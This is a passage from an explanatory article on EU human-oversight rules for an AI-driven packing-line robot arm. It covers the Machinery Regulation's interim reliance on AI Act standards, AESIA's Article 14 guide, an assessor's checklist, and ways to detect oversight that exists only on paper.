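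Article 20(10) of the Machinery Regulation temporarily lets robot makers rely on AI Act standards, including any on human oversight, until machinery has its own. The rule has little effect yet, because the Commission hasn't added the requirements on high-risk AI to machinery law and no oversight standard is in force. It also covers only the requirements on AI, so a maker can't use it to show that a robot's brakes work.

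Standards bodies are private institutions. A non-governmental organisation complained that the Commission hadn't done enough to make their standard-setting process transparent and inclusive, but the European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration.

### What the Spanish agency recommends

Until the standard is ready, AESIA's guide is one of the few official documents that go through Article 14 point by point. Its latest version dates from December 2025, so it doesn't reflect the July amendment. Its examples are an insulin pump and a system that grants social aid.

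For high-risk uses, the guide usually recommends that a person validate each action, even if there are many. For example, a doctor confirms every insulin dose. The guide doesn't particularly recommend letting the system act and having a person reverse the result afterwards, because some effects on people's rights are hard to undo. No one can validate each action of the packing-line arm in time, and some of its effects on people are also hard to undo. The guide accepts that validating every action is often impossible. A maker that departs from its recommendation should explain in the file why people can't review actions at this speed and which limits replace that review.

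The other recommendations fit a fast robot better. Whatever the level of autonomy, people must be able to deactivate the system immediately, and the firm should have a plan for continuing the work without it. Without such a plan, a supervisor on a packing line may hesitate to stop the robot, knowing that this will halt all deliveries. The system should record the action it proposed or took and the one the person finally chose. Training should include an evaluation and emphasize new versions of the data or the model.

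The guide ends with a list of 32 documents, 24 of which cover other articles of the Act, such as those on data and cybersecurity. The other eight include a description of the forced-error mode and a manual for interrupting the system. None is expressly a record of how supervisors performed when somebody used that mode, so a provider could complete the list without knowing whether its supervisors catch errors.

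### What an assessor should find in the file

The table lists what the file on the packing-line arm should contain, with a quick way to check each item.

| Item | What it should show | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification decision | The reasoning for each AI system, with a date and a name | Compare it with the advertising, which may promise a safety function that the decision denies |
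| Timing calculation | Measured stopping distances and a slow reaction time | Recalculate one case |
| Operating limits | Each limit with its reason and its history | Compare them with the values stored in the safety controller |
| Stop tests | Load, speed and reach in every run | Repeat the worst case |
| Supervisor tests | Every trial, with misses and needless stops | Count the test faults in the log |
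| Training and authority | The software version each person trained on, and a written right to stop | Ask somebody on the night shift |
| Logs | Events and joint data on a common clock | Request a random minute from four months ago |
| Incident review | The cause of each near miss and what changed afterwards | Follow one near miss through to a changed limit |

The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring after sale, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The incident review could follow that template once it exists.

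### Signs of compliance on paper only

Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing" for mentioning a human in the loop mainly to make a system look good. They suggest asking what effect the person has and whether any work has demonstrated it. They consider humanwashing likely if the person has no evident effect. On the packing line, an assessor can often answer these questions by reading the logs and spending an afternoon on site.

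When a supervisor lacks real authority to stop the robot, the records show few or no manual stops. Suppose the arm made 40 protective stops in six months but the supervisor never pressed the stop button, not even for a dropped jar. The supervisor may have seen no reason to, or may have learned that stopping the line is unwelcome. The assessor can ask about the last stop that turned out to be unnecessary and what happened to the person who made it. A bonus based on the number of cartons packed also discourages the supervisor from using a written right to stop the arm.

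Alerts that nobody had time to read are easy to find because the log shows when each one appeared. At four words a second, an 18-word warning takes 4.5 seconds to read. If it appeared 0.8 seconds before the protective stop, the supervisor can't have read it in time, though a report might still count it as a warning to the supervisor.

A report of a stop test with an empty gripper can look as convincing as one with a full load, even if the loaded arm takes longer to stop. Suppose an arm moving at 1.5 metres per second brakes at 5 metres per second squared when empty, but at 3 metres per second squared when holding a five-kilogram box at full reach. The load increases its braking distance from 22.5 to 37.5 centimetres, and a worker's hand could be within those extra 15 centimetres. If the test report doesn't mention the load, the assessor can put the heaviest permitted box in the gripper, clear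 the bench and press the stop button while the arm is swinging.
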